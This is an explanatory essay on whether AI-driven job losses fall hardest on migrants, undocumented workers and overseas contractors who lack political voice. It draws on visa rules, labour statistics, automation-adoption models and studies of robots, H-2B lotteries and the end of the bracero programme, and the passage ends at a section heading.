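# Who Absorbs AI Labour Displacement When Affected Workers Lack Political Voice

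## The question, the groups and the argument

AI labour displacement is the loss of work, hours or pay that follows when AI systems take over tasks people used to do. One claim is that this loss will fall mainly on temporary migrants, undocumented workers and contractors in other countries, who have little say in the decisions governments and firms make. The evidence is mixed and comes from farm machinery and migrant labour, episodes in which a group gained or lost the vote, industrial robots, and the first years of AI in offices.

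Suppose an American insurer buys an AI system that writes and runs software tests, and lays off two testers who did the same work. The first is a citizen. He files for unemployment insurance, spends four months looking for a job, and can vote that autumn for a candidate who promises to do something about layoffs like his. The second holds an H-1B visa, the main US permit for skilled temporary workers, and her right to stay depends on the job she has just lost. *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Shen, 2026), written on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, explains that she currently keeps her lawful status for up to 60 days, but the rule itself gives her no right to work in that time, and officials may shorten it. If no new employer sponsors her, she generally has to leave, though federal guidance reproduced by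 Temple University lists other ways to stay, some of them without permission to work. In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed abolishing the 60-day period, which would require workers like her to leave as soon as their jobs ended, as Heavey (2026) reported in *Trump administration proposes waiving grace period for H-1B holders after job loss*.

Both testers lost the same task to the same software. They may not have lost the same amount.

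### Losing a job and bearing the loss

Displacement includes more than layoffs. An employer can cut a tester's hours, or pay her less because software now does the hard part of her job. It can also stop replacing testers who quit, which hurts people it would otherwise have hired, though nobody can identify them.

When a worker loses a job, other people may bear part of the loss. Economists call the question of who bears it *incidence*, a term from the study of taxes. A shop hands the sales tax to the government, but if it raises its prices by the same amount, its customers bear the tax. To absorb a loss here means to bear its final cost after wages, prices, migration and public transfers have adjusted.

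In an invented example, the two testers each earned $2,000 a week. The citizen is out of work for 16 weeks and loses $32,000 in wages. Unemployment insurance pays him $500 a week, or $8,000, which shifts a quarter of the loss to the insurance fund and the employers who pay into it. He then takes a job that would otherwise have gone to another applicant, who bears part of the loss. The visa holder finds no sponsor and returns home, where similar work pays a third as much. Her parents stop receiving the money she used to send, and her landlord has an empty flat. The Americans who would have competed with her for the next job have one fewer rival, so her departure helps them if it affects them at all. Most of her loss now falls outside the United States. If she had stayed and accepted a lower wage elsewhere in the country, other workers there would have borne more of it.

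So a count of layoffs by nationality shows only who is displaced first, not who absorbs the displacement. Migration can prolong the later effects or cut them short.

### Exit, voice and the people who lack them

The terms "exit" and "voice" come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm, an organization or a state can exit by leaving it, or use voice by staying and trying to change it. Easy exit can weaken voice. Hirschman's starting case was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. The customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries, and the railway's managers could count on public money to cover the lost revenue. In other settings, a credible threat to leave makes complaints more effective.

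A worker on an employer-tied visa is badly placed both to quit and to complain. She can move to another firm only if that firm will sponsor her, so her threat to quit is weak. If she complains, she might lose her job, and with it the right to remain in the country. Leaving the country is a kind of exit, but it puts no pressure on anyone if her employer has already dismissed her.

Political voice is the power to influence decisions by voting, organizing, suing or protesting without risking removal. It comes in degrees, and four parts of it matter here: the vote, the freedom to organize or sue, eligibility for public support, and secure residence. Eligibility for public support is usually more a result of influence than a form of it, although a worker with some income between jobs is freer to organize, sue or protest. A *disenfranchised worker*, a narrower term, is someone with no effective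 vote in the state whose rules govern the job, whether because the law denies it, because officials deny it in practice, or because the worker lives abroad.

| Group | Vote | Organizing and suing | Public support | Secure residence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens barred from voting | No, while the bar lasts | Yes, with little protection in prison jobs | Mostly | Yes |
| Permanent residents | Only in some local elections | Yes | Mostly, often after a wait | Largely; some convictions lead to deportation |
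| Temporary migrants | No | In law, but dismissal can end the stay | Little | No |
| Undocumented workers | No | Partly in law; fear of removal deters use | Very little | No |
| Contractors abroad | Only at home | Hardly at all against the client firm | None from the client's state | At home only |

The first row includes people with felony convictions in many US states, and would once have included most Black citizens of the Deep South. Naturalized immigrants are missing from the table because they can vote. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, sorts foreign-born residents into four statuses and judges that two of them, naturalized citizenship and permanent residence, carry rights nearly equal to those of US-born citizens. On that reading, the sharp drop in rights comes below permanent residence, and the threat of deportation matters more than the vote.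 Contractors abroad fit the scheme worst. A data labeller in Nairobi may have full political rights in Kenya, but the Kenyan state has no authority over the client in California.

Immigrant workers have less voice in practice than their legal rights suggest. Foreign-born workers are consistently less likely than US-born workers to belong to a union, according to CEPR's *Foreign-Born Workers*, although the law lets both groups join in most jobs. The type of work they do could explain some of that gap. Lopez (2026), in *Immigrant Labor*, a brief for the anti-poverty group CLASP, argues that recent immigration enforcement and attacks on work permits have made immigrants less able to assert the rights they do have. This is an advocate's account, but it describes the same mechanism as the table, in which a right to sue is less useful to someone who might be exposed to immigration enforcement by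 appearing in court.

Employers with votes, money and lawyers sometimes speak up for workers who have few of those things, which gives the workers a borrowed voice. The Chamber of Commerce, for example, objected to the end of the 60-day period partly because its members want to recruit laid-off visa holders who are already in the country. It seems doubtful that employers would keep speaking up for these workers once software could do the same work.

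### How many workers

The foreign-born made up 19.1% of the US civilian labour force in 2025, or 32.7 million people out of 170.8 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Foreign-Born Workers* (2026). This is the figure most often cited in discussions of migrants and AI, but it is about twice as large as the one relevant to the argument, because many of those workers are citizens. KFF, a health research organization, analysed the same household survey in *The Role of Immigrants in the U.S. Health Care Workforce* (2026) and counted 14.8 million noncitizen workers in April 2026, alongside 16.0 million naturalized and 126.7 million US-born workers. Noncitizens were therefore about 9.4% of the workforce. Census data averaged over 2019 to 2023 gave 8.3%, according to Axios' *These industries are the most reliant on noncitizen workers* (2025).

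Even the 9.4% figure includes permanent residents, whose position is fairly secure. The Bureau's survey does not separate legal statuses, so researchers have to estimate them. The Migration Policy Institute, for instance, uses a survey in which noncitizens report whether they hold a green card to estimate status in a much larger survey without that question, based on traits such as country of birth, year of entry and education. The Economic Policy Institute's *Nearly half of all immigrants are U.S. citizens*, adapting Pew Research Center estimates, puts the whole foreign-born population in 2022 at 49% naturalized, 24% permanent residents, 23% unauthorized and 4% temporary. If noncitizen workers divide in the same proportions as all noncitizens, a little over half of them lack secure residence, or roughly 5% of the US workforce. The true figure may well be higher, because unauthorized immigrants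 are mostly of working age and Pew's later estimate for 2023, reported by CBS News, was about 14 million unauthorized immigrants, compared with 11.0 million in the 2022 figures.

The recent trend is less clear than the level. KFF found 600,000 fewer noncitizen workers in April 2026 than in January 2025 and over 800,000 more naturalized ones, so the immigrant total barely changed. The National Foundation for American Policy's *U.S. Labor Force Analysis* (2026), which uses the same survey, found a drop of 1.4 million foreign-born workers between January 2025 and June 2026. The two extra months probably don't explain the gap. KFF warns that immigrants may have become afraid to take part in the survey, and some who do take part may be giving safer answers about their citizenship. Researchers would need to account for these problems with the data before attributing a fall in noncitizen employment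 to AI.

### The argument

Put as carefully as its defenders could wish, the claim runs as follows.

1. Employers treat disenfranchised workers and machines as substitutes.
2. A lack of political voice makes it easier to replace these workers and less likely that anyone will compensate them.
3. The losses stay with the displaced workers, who cannot pass them on.
4. AI can do the work that these workers do.

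Therefore the losses from AI displacement will concentrate on disenfranchised workers.

Noncitizens make up 9.4% of the US workforce, so if AI destroyed a million US jobs at random, about 94,000 of them would belong to noncitizens. For losses to "concentrate" on noncitizens, as the conclusion claims, their share of the final losses must be clearly above 9.4%. Contractors abroad aren't part of the US workforce, so their share must instead be out of proportion to the work they do for the firms concerned. The premises must also be true of the same people. If the second holds only for strawberry pickers and the fourth only for programmers, the conclusion follows for neither group.

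Premise 1 would fail if employers who lost their migrant workers hired local people at higher pay, switched crops or closed, and bought no more machines than other employers. The best-known test is the end of the bracero programme, which had brought Mexican farm workers to the United States until 1964. The Department of Homeland Security's forecast for the visa rule, as Heavey quotes it, is that employers will either offer the jobs to equally qualified Americans or petition for visa workers again. It doesn't include employers who buy software instead. The premise also has an internal difficulty, because employers have a reason to keep workers without voice and put off buying machines if those workers are cheap and compliant. Substitution alone therefore doesn't show whether these workers are more likely to be replaced. For the argument to work, the ease of dismissing them must outweigh their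 low cost.

It would count against premise 2 if workers with and without voice, in the same jobs and facing the same machines, lost work at the same rate and got the same help afterwards, or if a group won the vote and nothing changed for its members. Eligibility for public support is one of the four parts of voice, so it is true by definition that workers who lack that part receive fewer benefits. The premise has content only if the lack of a vote, or of the freedom to organize, explains why the help is missing.

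People who write about migrants and automation tend to skip premise 3, which is about who bears the loss. Evidence that displaced migrants soon find similar work at similar pay would refute it. So would evidence that their arrival in other jobs pushes down the wages of citizens there, or that employers, customers or taxpayers end up paying. The premise is most plausible for workers who have to leave the country and least plausible for those who can move freely within it.

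The fourth premise seems the most doubtful at first. According to KFF, noncitizen immigrants were 26% of US agricultural workers and 18% of construction workers in 2024, and language models do not do the physical work in those jobs. Bureau of Labor Statistics data show that 13.6% of employed foreign-born workers have sales and office jobs, compared with 19.9% of native-born workers. If AI mostly takes desk work, citizens may well be more exposed. The premise looks stronger for H-1B programmers and contractors abroad, and AI-run robots could strengthen it for the other groups.

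A rival version of the thesis reverses the role of voice. Omair Ahmad, in an opinion piece for The Wire, an Indian news site, argues that ageing rich countries need either more migrants or fewer workers, and that AI appeals to those in power because a robot will never challenge their position. His example is Sadiq Khan, who became Mayor of London and whose parents had moved to Britain in 1968 to work as a bus driver and a seamstress. On this view, migrants lose out to machines because they or their children will eventually *gain* a voice. Ahmad's evidence for this claim about the motives of states and dominant groups is demographic. He also cites a survey in which nearly all executives expected AI to shrink their workforces, but the survey does not show that they had politics in mind, and lower costs would explain their answer just as well. If Ahmad is right, guest workers in the Gulf states,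 who will almost never become citizens, should be under less pressure from machines than migrants on a path to citizenship. The four-premise argument suggests that the guest workers should be under more pressure.

### How researchers separate the machine from everything else

Much of the evidence on these premises comes from two research designs. *Difference-in-differences* compares the change in a group affected by some event with the change in a similar group that was not affected. Suppose a government removes most migrant pickers from county A and none from county B. Over five years, harvesting machines per 100 farms rise from 20 to 35 in A and from 18 to 25 in B. The increase of 7 in B suggests that machines were spreading anyway, so the estimated effect of the removal is 15 − 7 = 8 machines per 100 farms. This estimate is valid only if A would have had the same increase as B had the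 pickers stayed. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the two counties had similar trends before the removal.

A *shift-share* design suits a shock that hits every place at once but hits some harder than others. It multiplies each industry's or occupation's share of local jobs, measured before the shock, by the national change in employment in that industry or occupation, and adds up the results. Suppose clerical jobs were 20% of employment in city X and 5% in city Y, and AI then cuts clerical jobs nationally by 10% and affects no other jobs. The predicted loss is 0.20 × 10% = 2% of jobs in X and 0.05 × 10% = 0.5% in Y, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. If noncitizen employment actually falls by 4% in X and 1% in Y, the gap is 3 points, or 2 points for each point of predicted loss. If the same calculation for citizens gives 1, noncitizens have lost twice as much for the same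 exposure. The estimate is unreliable if cities with many clerks were likely to lose jobs for some other reason.

Both designs measure differences between places, so they cannot detect a loss that affects all places equally. Migration also distorts the estimates. If displaced workers move from city X to city Y, employment falls in X and rises in Y, so the gap between the cities overstates the damage. If they instead return to their home country, employment falls in X without a matching rise in unemployment, and the data do not cover what happens to their incomes.

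## How employers choose between migrant workers and machines

An employer who is considering a machine compares two yearly bills. The first is the cost of the machine: interest and depreciation on the purchase price, plus power, repairs and someone to look after it. The second is what the firm pays the people who do the same work now. If the machine costs *c* a year and does the work of *n* workers, each of whom costs *w*, buying it saves money when

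c < n × w, which is the same as w > c / n.

The ratio c / n is a threshold wage, above which a firm automates and below which it keeps its workers.

Suppose a packing machine costs 60,000 a year and replaces four workers, so automating saves money if each worker costs more than 15,000 a year. One firm employs four migrants at 13,000 each. It spends 52,000 on their wages, and switching to the machine would cost it an extra 8,000 a year. Another firm employs four citizens at 17,000 each, or 68,000, and saves 8,000 a year by automating. Some years later, the cost of the machine falls to 40,000 a year, which lowers the threshold to 10,000 per worker, and the first firm replaces its workers too.

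Low pay therefore delays migrants' replacement but does not prevent it once machines are cheap enough. The example shows in numbers the difficulty within premise 1. Migrants and the machine are substitutes, yet employers replace citizens first because they cost more.

### The cost of letting people go

Workers with some voice can make it expensive to replace them. They may be entitled to severance pay or retraining under their contracts, or they may strike or sue. If these costs, spread over the life of the machine, come to *d* a year, the firm automates only when c + d < n × w. Suppose *d* is 20,000 for the second firm if it replaces the four citizens, while the migrants can be sent home at no cost.

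| | Four migrants | Four citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly wage bill | 52,000 | 68,000 |
| Yearly cost of dismissing them | 0 | 20,000 |
| Firm automates when the machine costs less than | 52,000 | 48,000 |

The migrants now lose their jobs first. This happens only if the extra cost of dismissing citizens exceeds the extra cost of employing them, which here is 16,000 a year, or nearly a quarter of their pay. A firm can also avoid most of the dismissal costs by waiting until citizens quit or retire before installing the machine, so these costs do more to protect current employees than to preserve their jobs after they leave.

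Besides the wage, the *w* in the rule includes the cost of recruiting, visa paperwork, and orders a firm turns down while a post is empty. An employer who cannot find pickers at any reasonable wage faces a very high *w* even if the posted wage has not changed. Labour can therefore be scarce enough to justify a machine without any visible rise in pay, as in some of the evidence below.

### When scarce labour encourages invention

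The adoption rule applies to machines that already exist, but someone has to develop them first. In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010), the economist Daron Acemoglu concluded that the effect of a worker shortage on this development depends on the technology.

Output is a function G(L, θ) of the number of workers, L, and the level of technology, θ. Firms and inventors raise θ until a little more of it adds only as much to output as it costs. When L falls, the direction in which that point moves depends on the sign of the cross-derivative ∂²G/∂L∂θ. This measures how better technology changes the marginal product of labour, which is the output that one additional worker adds. It also measures how an additional worker changes the value of better technology. If it is negative, better technology lowers the marginal product of labour, and losing workers makes the technology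 more valuable. Acemoglu calls such technology strongly labour-saving, and labour scarcity encourages it. If the cross-derivative is positive, better technology raises the marginal product of labour, and scarcity discourages it because fewer workers are left to use it.

A fruit farm might consider two inventions, a conveyor belt that follows the pickers through the field and a picking robot. The belt lets each picker harvest an extra $500 worth of fruit a year, so it is worth $50,000 a year with 100 pickers but only $30,000 with 60. The robot is worth more when the farm has fewer pickers. A farm with 100 pickers already harvests its whole crop, so the robot can save it only wages, but a farm with 60 can use the robot to harvest fruit that would otherwise rot. If the government removes 40 pickers, the farm has less reason to buy the belt and more reason to buy the robot.

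Machines have not always replaced unskilled workers. *People and Machines* (Lafortune, Tessada and Lewis, 2019) used immigration into US counties between 1860 and 1930 to estimate how capital and skill interacted in manufacturing. At the start of that period, capital complemented both literate and illiterate workers, but illiterate workers more, so a factory owner who lost unskilled immigrants would have had less use for new machinery. This began to shift towards skilled workers only around 1890. Premise 1 therefore depends on the technology and the period.

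Some AI products help workers do their jobs, and others replace them. A coding assistant that speeds up programmers is worth more to a firm that employs many of them. Firms that cannot hire enough programmers have more use for an agent that completes whole tasks alone. If Acemoglu's argument applies to AI, tighter limits on skilled-worker visas would increase demand for agents.

### Factories, robots and patents

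In *Immigration, Skill Mix, and the Choice of Technique*, Lewis (2005) found that American factories used fewer manufacturing technologies where less-skilled workers were more plentiful. The data came from government surveys in 1988 and 1993, which each asked around 10,000 plants, in industries such as metal products, machinery and electronics, which of 17 technologies they used. These included robots, automated inspection and automated handling of materials, which take over work that less-skilled people do on the shop floor. Immigrants tend to settle where earlier arrivals from the same country live, and Lewis used those old settlement patterns to isolate differences in the local supply of less-skilled labour that the factories had not caused. Where the ratio of high-school dropouts to other workers was 10 percentage points higher, a typical worker's plant used about half a technology fewer,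 from an average of six. Some plants gave up technology they had already installed.

In *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity*, Lewis (2011) finds that plants in the cities where less-skilled labour was about to grow fastest started with similar automation plans to plants elsewhere, but then adopted significantly less machinery per unit of output. This is evidence against the possibility that cities with many immigrants had simply attracted factories with less ambitious plans to automate. The machines that factories did buy replaced the least-skilled workers and complemented middle-skilled ones. In *Immigration and Production Technology*, a survey of the field, Lewis (2012) reports that if the ratio of high-school graduates to dropouts rises by 10%, the share of output that goes to capital rises by about 1.7%.

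According to the survey, when factories can adjust their machinery, immigration changes the relative pay of skilled and unskilled workers about 40% less than the standard model predicts, because factories absorb the newcomers partly by buying fewer machines. The same reasoning suggests that when migrants leave, machines will fill part of the gap, and the remaining low-skilled workers will gain less than they might hope. The end of the bracero programme is a test of that prediction.

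In *Automation and Low-Skill Labor*, Mann and Pozzoli (2022) studied robot adoption at 5,589 Danish firms, nearly all with more than 50 employees, across 97 municipalities from 1995 to 2019. They counted a firm as adopting a robot in any year it imported one. Over that period, the share of workers born outside the rich Western countries rose from about 1.5% to almost 8%. From 1986 to 1998, the Danish government had assigned refugees to municipalities without regard to local economic conditions, and later arrivals often joined compatriots there. Mann and Pozzoli therefore built a shift-share measure that allocates each year's national total of migrants from a given country across municipalities according to where people from that country lived in 1993.

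Mann and Pozzoli's main estimate is that a rise of one percentage point in the share of non-Western migrants lowers the yearly chance that a firm imports a robot by 0.3 percentage points, or 7% of the average chance of 4.2%. The effect on a firm's first robot purchase is smaller, about 2%, and much of the response seems to come from existing robot users expanding more slowly. Two further results are consistent with migrants substituting for robots. Western migrants, who are mostly skilled, have no detectable effect on robots, and non-Western migration has no significant effect on the total stock of buildings and equipment, though the second estimate is imprecise. *Robots and Immigration* (2024), the article they later published from this work, points to prime working age and low skill as traits that make migrants especially close substitutes for robots.

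Import records miss firms that buy robots from Danish dealers, and they matched only 424 of the 2,090 responses in an official survey that reported using robots. But the estimate holds when Mann and Pozzoli keep only the cases on which the two sources agree. A second problem is more troubling. When they let the effect vary with the local migrant share, robot imports at first rise with migration and fall only at higher shares. They put the turning point at 4% of the workforce, but their own coefficients imply nearly 6%, which is above the average share in their data. So the 7% figure probably describes municipalities with many migrants better than it describes Denmark as a whole.

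Firms that can hire migrants also develop fewer machines, at least for a time. *Labor supply and automation innovation* (Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler, 2024) studies the roughly 2.5 million ethnic Germans who moved to Germany from Eastern Europe between 1990 and 2006. Most had worked in manual jobs. From 1996, most West German states assigned new arrivals to districts by quota, and anyone who moved away within three years lost welfare benefits. The paper compares 127 labour-market regions before and after the quotas, using European patents that a text classifier had labelled as automation or non-automation. An inflow equal to 10% of a region's low-skilled workforce lowered the automation share of its patents by about 3.3 percentage points, from an average of 26.9%, or 2.5 fewer automation patents a year in the average region. The number of other patents did not fall.

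The details match Acemoglu's account of scarcity quite well. The effect came mostly from large manufacturers and from patents on production processes, which suggests that firms were inventing machines for their own factories. It appeared only in regions where labour was already scarce. Wages did not fall, which Danzer and colleagues attribute to strong unions and regulation, but employers found it easier to fill posts. The effect peaked in the fourth year and then faded towards zero, while fewer ethnic Germans were arriving each year. A wave of migrant labour seems to delay automation research for a few years without permanently changing its course.

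These studies support premise 1 as a claim about low-skilled labour, but much less as a claim about disenfranchised workers. German officials naturalized the ethnic Germans at the reception centre, so these newcomers could vote from the start and lacked only the freedom to move around the country without losing benefits. Many of the Danish migrants could vote in local elections after a few years, and collective agreements set a minimum for their pay. If firms substitute between newcomers and machines even when the newcomers can vote, their choice depends on the supply and price of labour. Political voice affects that choice only by changing the supply of labour, its price or the cost of dismissal.

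### Firms that lose a visa lottery

Workers on H-2B visas more closely resemble the workers in the argument. The visa lets migrants work temporarily in the United States in seasonal jobs outside farming, such as landscaping, hotel work and seafood processing. They are tied to one employer and cannot vote. Employers ask for more of these visas than the law allows, and a lottery decides whose applications officials process first. Firms that win and firms that lose should therefore be alike on average, so researchers can compare them directly.

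*The Effect of Low-Skill Immigration Restrictions on US Firms and Workers* (2022), by Michael Clemens and Ethan Lewis, uses a survey of firms that entered the 2021 lottery for H-2B visas. Firms that could employ 10% more immigrants produced about 1.6% more. They did not employ fewer Americans and may have employed slightly more, though that estimate is imprecise. *Low-Wage Jobs, Foreign-Born Workers, and Firm Performance* (2023), by Catalina Amuedo-Dorantes and colleagues, uses administrative records and reports a similar result. Access to H-2B workers raised a firm's revenue and its chance of survival, displaced few other employees and left average pay unchanged.

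The losing firms' output fell, whereas it should have held up if they had been able to replace the missing migrants with machines or local workers. This counts against premise 1 for this group of workers over this period. One likely reason is that no machine on the market could clean hotel rooms or plant shrubs at a sensible price. The other is that a machine takes many years to earn back its price, while a firm that loses the lottery one spring may win the next. The packing firm that employs migrants at 52,000 would be foolish to commit to a 60,000 machine for ten years because it was short of workers for one season. A permanent ban on migrant labour gives employers a much stronger reason to invest than losing one lottery does, so the lottery studies and the factory studies are compatible.

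### How many workers a robot is worth

Migrants and robots can also both compete with the workers already in an industry. Borjas and Freeman (2019), in *From Immigrants to Robots*, compared the two in 26 US industries between 2004 and 2016, using survey data on 19.5 million individual workers and a trade federation's count of industrial robots shipped to each industry. They treat both as additions to the supply of labour. If a robot does the work of γ existing workers and an immigrant does the work of θ, then adding ΔR robots and ΔM immigrants to an industry with L workers changes wages by

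−(γΔR + θΔM) / [L × (s + d)],

where *s* and *d* here measure how strongly the supply of labour and the demand for it respond to wages. Those responses are the same whether the new competitor is a person or a machine. Dividing the estimated effect of robots by the estimated effect of immigrants therefore cancels them out and leaves γ/θ, the number of immigrants to which one robot is equivalent.

Firms buy robots when wages are high, and immigrants move to places where wages are high, so simple correlations would understate the harm from both. Borjas and Freeman corrected for this by predicting American robot purchases from shipments to the same industries in Japan and Germany, and by predicting where immigrants work from the 1970 pattern. They estimated that one more robot per 100 workers lowered the hourly pay of native-born workers in the industry by about 1.2%, roughly three times the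 0.4% drop from one more immigrant per 100 workers. Each extra robot was also associated with about 2.5 fewer jobs.

Until 2016 there were too few robots for this to matter much overall. American industry received roughly 10,000 to 30,000 robots a year, while immigrant workers arrived in the hundreds of thousands. The estimates also cover only the industries that bought the robots, so they leave out any jobs that appeared elsewhere.

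The figure of two or three workers per robot gives a rough value for *n* in the adoption rule, and Borjas and Freeman also provide one for *c*. They cite a dealer's estimate that an industrial robot cost $50,000 to $80,000, or $100,000 to $150,000 with the equipment needed for a particular job. They assume the system costs $50,000 a year to run, including depreciation. If it replaces two workers, the threshold is $25,000 a year per worker. An average American employee cost about $75,000 a year with benefits, so the robot would pay for itself in less than two years. Low pay would protect a migrant from such a machine only if she cost her employer no more than a third of that average.

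Yet robots were almost absent from the industries that relied most on immigrants. In 2016 immigrants held about 35% of jobs in textiles, 30% in agriculture and 24% in construction, and all three had close to zero robots per 100 workers. Car makers had 12 robots per 100 workers and an immigrant share of 11%. Price cannot fully explain this, because even in agriculture typical full-time pay was around $29,000 a year, above the $25,000 threshold. Robots of that period could weld a car door but could not reliably pick a ripe strawberry or sew limp cloth. Where a machine cannot do the job at all, *n* is zero and no wage is high enough to make employers adopt it. Computer manufacturing had both many robots and many immigrants, so a high immigrant share did not in itself prevent employers from using robots.

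### Why better-paid workers may go first

Car workers also had strong unions and good wages, which may be part of why their employers bought so many robots. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, develops this point using the idea of a *rent*, meaning pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere. A rent may come from a union contract, a company's pay policy or a firm's wish to keep its staff loyal. A firm that automates a job saves the whole wage, including the rent, so it has most to gain from automating jobs with high rents.

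The packing example shows why this can be wasteful. Suppose the citizens paid 17,000 could earn 12,000 in other work, so each earns a rent, or extra pay, of 5,000. The machine costs 15,000 per worker replaced. The firm saves 2,000 and the worker loses 5,000, so together they are 3,000 worse off. Using American data from 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that such losses cancelled 60 to 90% of the productivity gains from automation. They also find that automation narrowed pay differences among workers of the same type, as we would expect if the best paid among them lost most.

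Bargaining power raises workers' pay, and higher pay gives employers more reason to replace them with machines. The workers with the least power are therefore among the last to be replaced, which is a serious problem for the four-premise argument.

The objection concerns the order in which workers lose their jobs, but those who lose them later can lose more. Suppose a migrant earns 13,000 and would have to return to a country where similar work pays a third as much. Losing the job would cost her nearly 8,700 a year, compared with 5,000 for the higher-paid citizen. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, she has the larger rent, although it comes from crossing a border and gives her no bargaining power. Her employer considers only her wage, so it replaces her later than the citizen.

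The model that Mann and Pozzoli use to explain their Danish results contains a similar asymmetry. Robots do the same tasks as low-skilled workers at a fixed yearly cost. If low-skilled workers cost less than that, firms import no robots. If they would cost more, firms import robots until the low-skilled wage falls to the cost of a robot. After that, any drop in the price of robots lowers the wage by the same proportion. Natives in the model can move into skilled work, where pay rises as robots get cheaper, but migrants cannot. In the simple case where skilled and unskilled tasks each receive half of total income, halving the price of robots halves migrants' pay and doubles the pay for a unit of skilled work. The model assumes that migrants can only do low-skilled tasks, so it isn't evidence for premise 3, but it does illustrate the premise's requirement that only one of the two groups can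 move to better work.

Workers who lack political voice are not always poorly paid. A programmer on an H-1B visa cannot vote but may earn well over $100,000, so her employer has as much reason to automate her work as an equally paid citizen's. Such workers lack the protection that low wages can offer against automation, so who loses their job first could depend on who is easier to dismiss.

### What falling AI prices change

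The faster machines get cheaper, the less time passes between employers replacing expensive workers and replacing cheap ones. In the packing example, ignoring dismissal costs, the employer replaces the citizens when the machine's yearly cost drops below 68,000 and the migrants when it drops below 52,000. If the cost falls by 5% a year, as it might for machinery, the migrants keep their jobs about five years longer than the citizens. If it halves every year, which is quite possible for software, they keep them less than five months longer, so their lower pay gives them little protection.

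Besides buying an AI system, a firm has to connect it to its records, reorganize the work and pay someone to check the output. If these extra costs came to 55,000 a year in the packing example, a firm that got the software for free would still save money by replacing the citizens, who cost 68,000, but not the migrants, who cost 52,000. Borjas and Freeman describe industrial robots whose price roughly doubled once equipment for the particular job was added. If AI has similar setup costs, low pay could protect workers for much longer than the price of the software alone would suggest. AI that can set itself up and check its own work would remove that protection.

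A firm that loses a visa lottery can rent an AI system by the month, so a temporary shortage of staff may be enough to justify trying one, though it would never justify a ten-year investment in machinery. An employer who fails to get a visa for a bookkeeper might then have less reason to wait for next year's lottery. The weak substitution found in the H-2B studies is therefore a poor guide to desk jobs.

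Contractors abroad are the extreme case. Suppose a client firm pays four of them 4,000 a year each to label images, or 16,000 in total. They cost less than an AI system that takes 20,000 a year to run and supervise, though that system would long since have replaced anyone on an American wage. But the client owes them no severance and can end the contract at short notice, so nothing is left to delay the switch once the system's full cost drops below 16,000.

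## What employers did when migrant workers were shut out

On 31 December 1964, the United States ended the agreements under which it had admitted Mexican farm workers, called *braceros*, since 1942. American growers lost these workers permanently, whereas a firm that loses a visa lottery goes short of workers for a season. At its height, the programme supplied almost half a million braceros a year, usually on contracts of six weeks to six months. They had no vote in the United States and had to leave when their contracts ran out. If employers treat such workers and machines as substitutes, as premise 1 requires, machines should have spread fastest on the farms the braceros left.

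The government began excluding braceros in March 1962 by forcing growers to pay them much more, and finished by closing the bracero programme. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations wanted to create jobs and raise pay for American farm workers, not to mechanize farms, and most people thought exclusion was almost certain to do so. A Berkeley sociologist told Congress that by extending the programme it had "passed a law which repeals the law of supply and demand". A few economists disagreed, including Lamar Jones and James Christian, who predicted in 1965 that growers would mechanize so heavily that almost nothing would remain of any rise in wages.

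### What happened to wages

Two studies in the early 1980s tried to determine whether excluding braceros raised farm wages, but one had no counts of braceros by state and the other did not account for the nationwide rise in farm wages. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, found the missing counts in government and presidential archives. They used difference-in-differences to test whether wages rose more after 1964 in states where braceros had been a larger share of seasonal farm workers in 1955. The share was above 20% in six states, including California and Texas, and about 3 to 4% in another 17, while 23 states had no braceros. The six states with the largest shares lost about a third of their hired seasonal labour, according to NBER's summary of the study, *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers*.

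To work out how much wages should have risen, Clemens and colleagues started from a standard model of a farm that combines labour, land and capital. If braceros make up a share B/L of the workforce and all of them leave, the wage of the remaining workers rises by roughly

B/L × [ s_K × s_L/(s_L + s_T) × 1/μ + s_T/(s_L + s_T) × 1/σ ].

Here s_K, s_L and s_T are the shares of farm income that go to capital, labour and land, with materials such as fertilizer counted under land. μ measures how easily growers can swap capital for the other inputs, and σ measures how easily they can swap labour for land. Wages rise less when these swaps are easier. For postwar American farming, the three shares are about 54%, 39% and 7%, and both μ and σ are about 1.6, so the term in brackets is roughly 0.4.

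The first term in the bracket represents the productivity each remaining worker gains when fewer workers share the same tractors and trucks. If growers get rid of equipment they no longer have enough workers to use, that gain disappears and the bracket shrinks to about 0.1.

| Where braceros were 30% of seasonal labour | Change in hourly farm wages |
|---|---|
| Predicted, if growers adjust nothing | +12% |
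| Predicted, if growers adjust only capital | +3% |
| Estimated from the data | −2.5% (95% interval: −6.3% to +1.4%) |

Real farm wages rose in the states that had relied on braceros, but no faster than in states with only a few, and more slowly than in states with none. The data are inconsistent with even the smaller predicted rise. Clemens and colleagues also found no detectable increase in the number of American seasonal workers, but this result is much less precise. The standard errors are consistent with a rise of about a fifth in a state with a 30% bracero share, which would have replaced nearly half the missing braceros.

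### Why fewer workers need not mean higher pay

An employer could lose a third of his workforce without having to pay the rest more, which seems odd. Clemens and colleagues attribute this to growers already using two ways of harvesting the same crop.

Suppose a valley has 100 tomato fields and 350 pickers. A field picked by hand needs four workers and brings in $10,000 a season after all costs except wages and rent. A field picked by machine needs two workers but brings in only $8,000, because the grower has to pay for the machine. Both methods leave the same amount for rent when

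10,000 − 4w = 8,000 − 2w,

which means a seasonal wage, w, of $1,000. This is the threshold wage from the adoption rule. If pickers cost more than that, every grower would switch to the machine, 150 people would be out of work, and the wage would fall again. If they cost less, every grower would want to pick by hand, which takes 400 workers, and competition for pickers would push the wage up. So the wage stays at $1,000 as long as some growers use each method.

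With 350 pickers, growers harvest 75 fields by hand and 25 by machine. If the government sends 100 pickers home, the remaining 250 are enough to harvest 25 fields by hand and 75 by machine, and they still earn $1,000. Pay would start to rise only if fewer than 200 pickers remained, because every field would then have a machine and growers would have no cheaper method to switch to.

Growers of a crop that no machine can harvest may have to raise wages when workers leave, but only up to the point where another use of the land is equally profitable. Beyond that point, they plant something else or leave the field fallow.

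### Tomatoes, lettuce and patents

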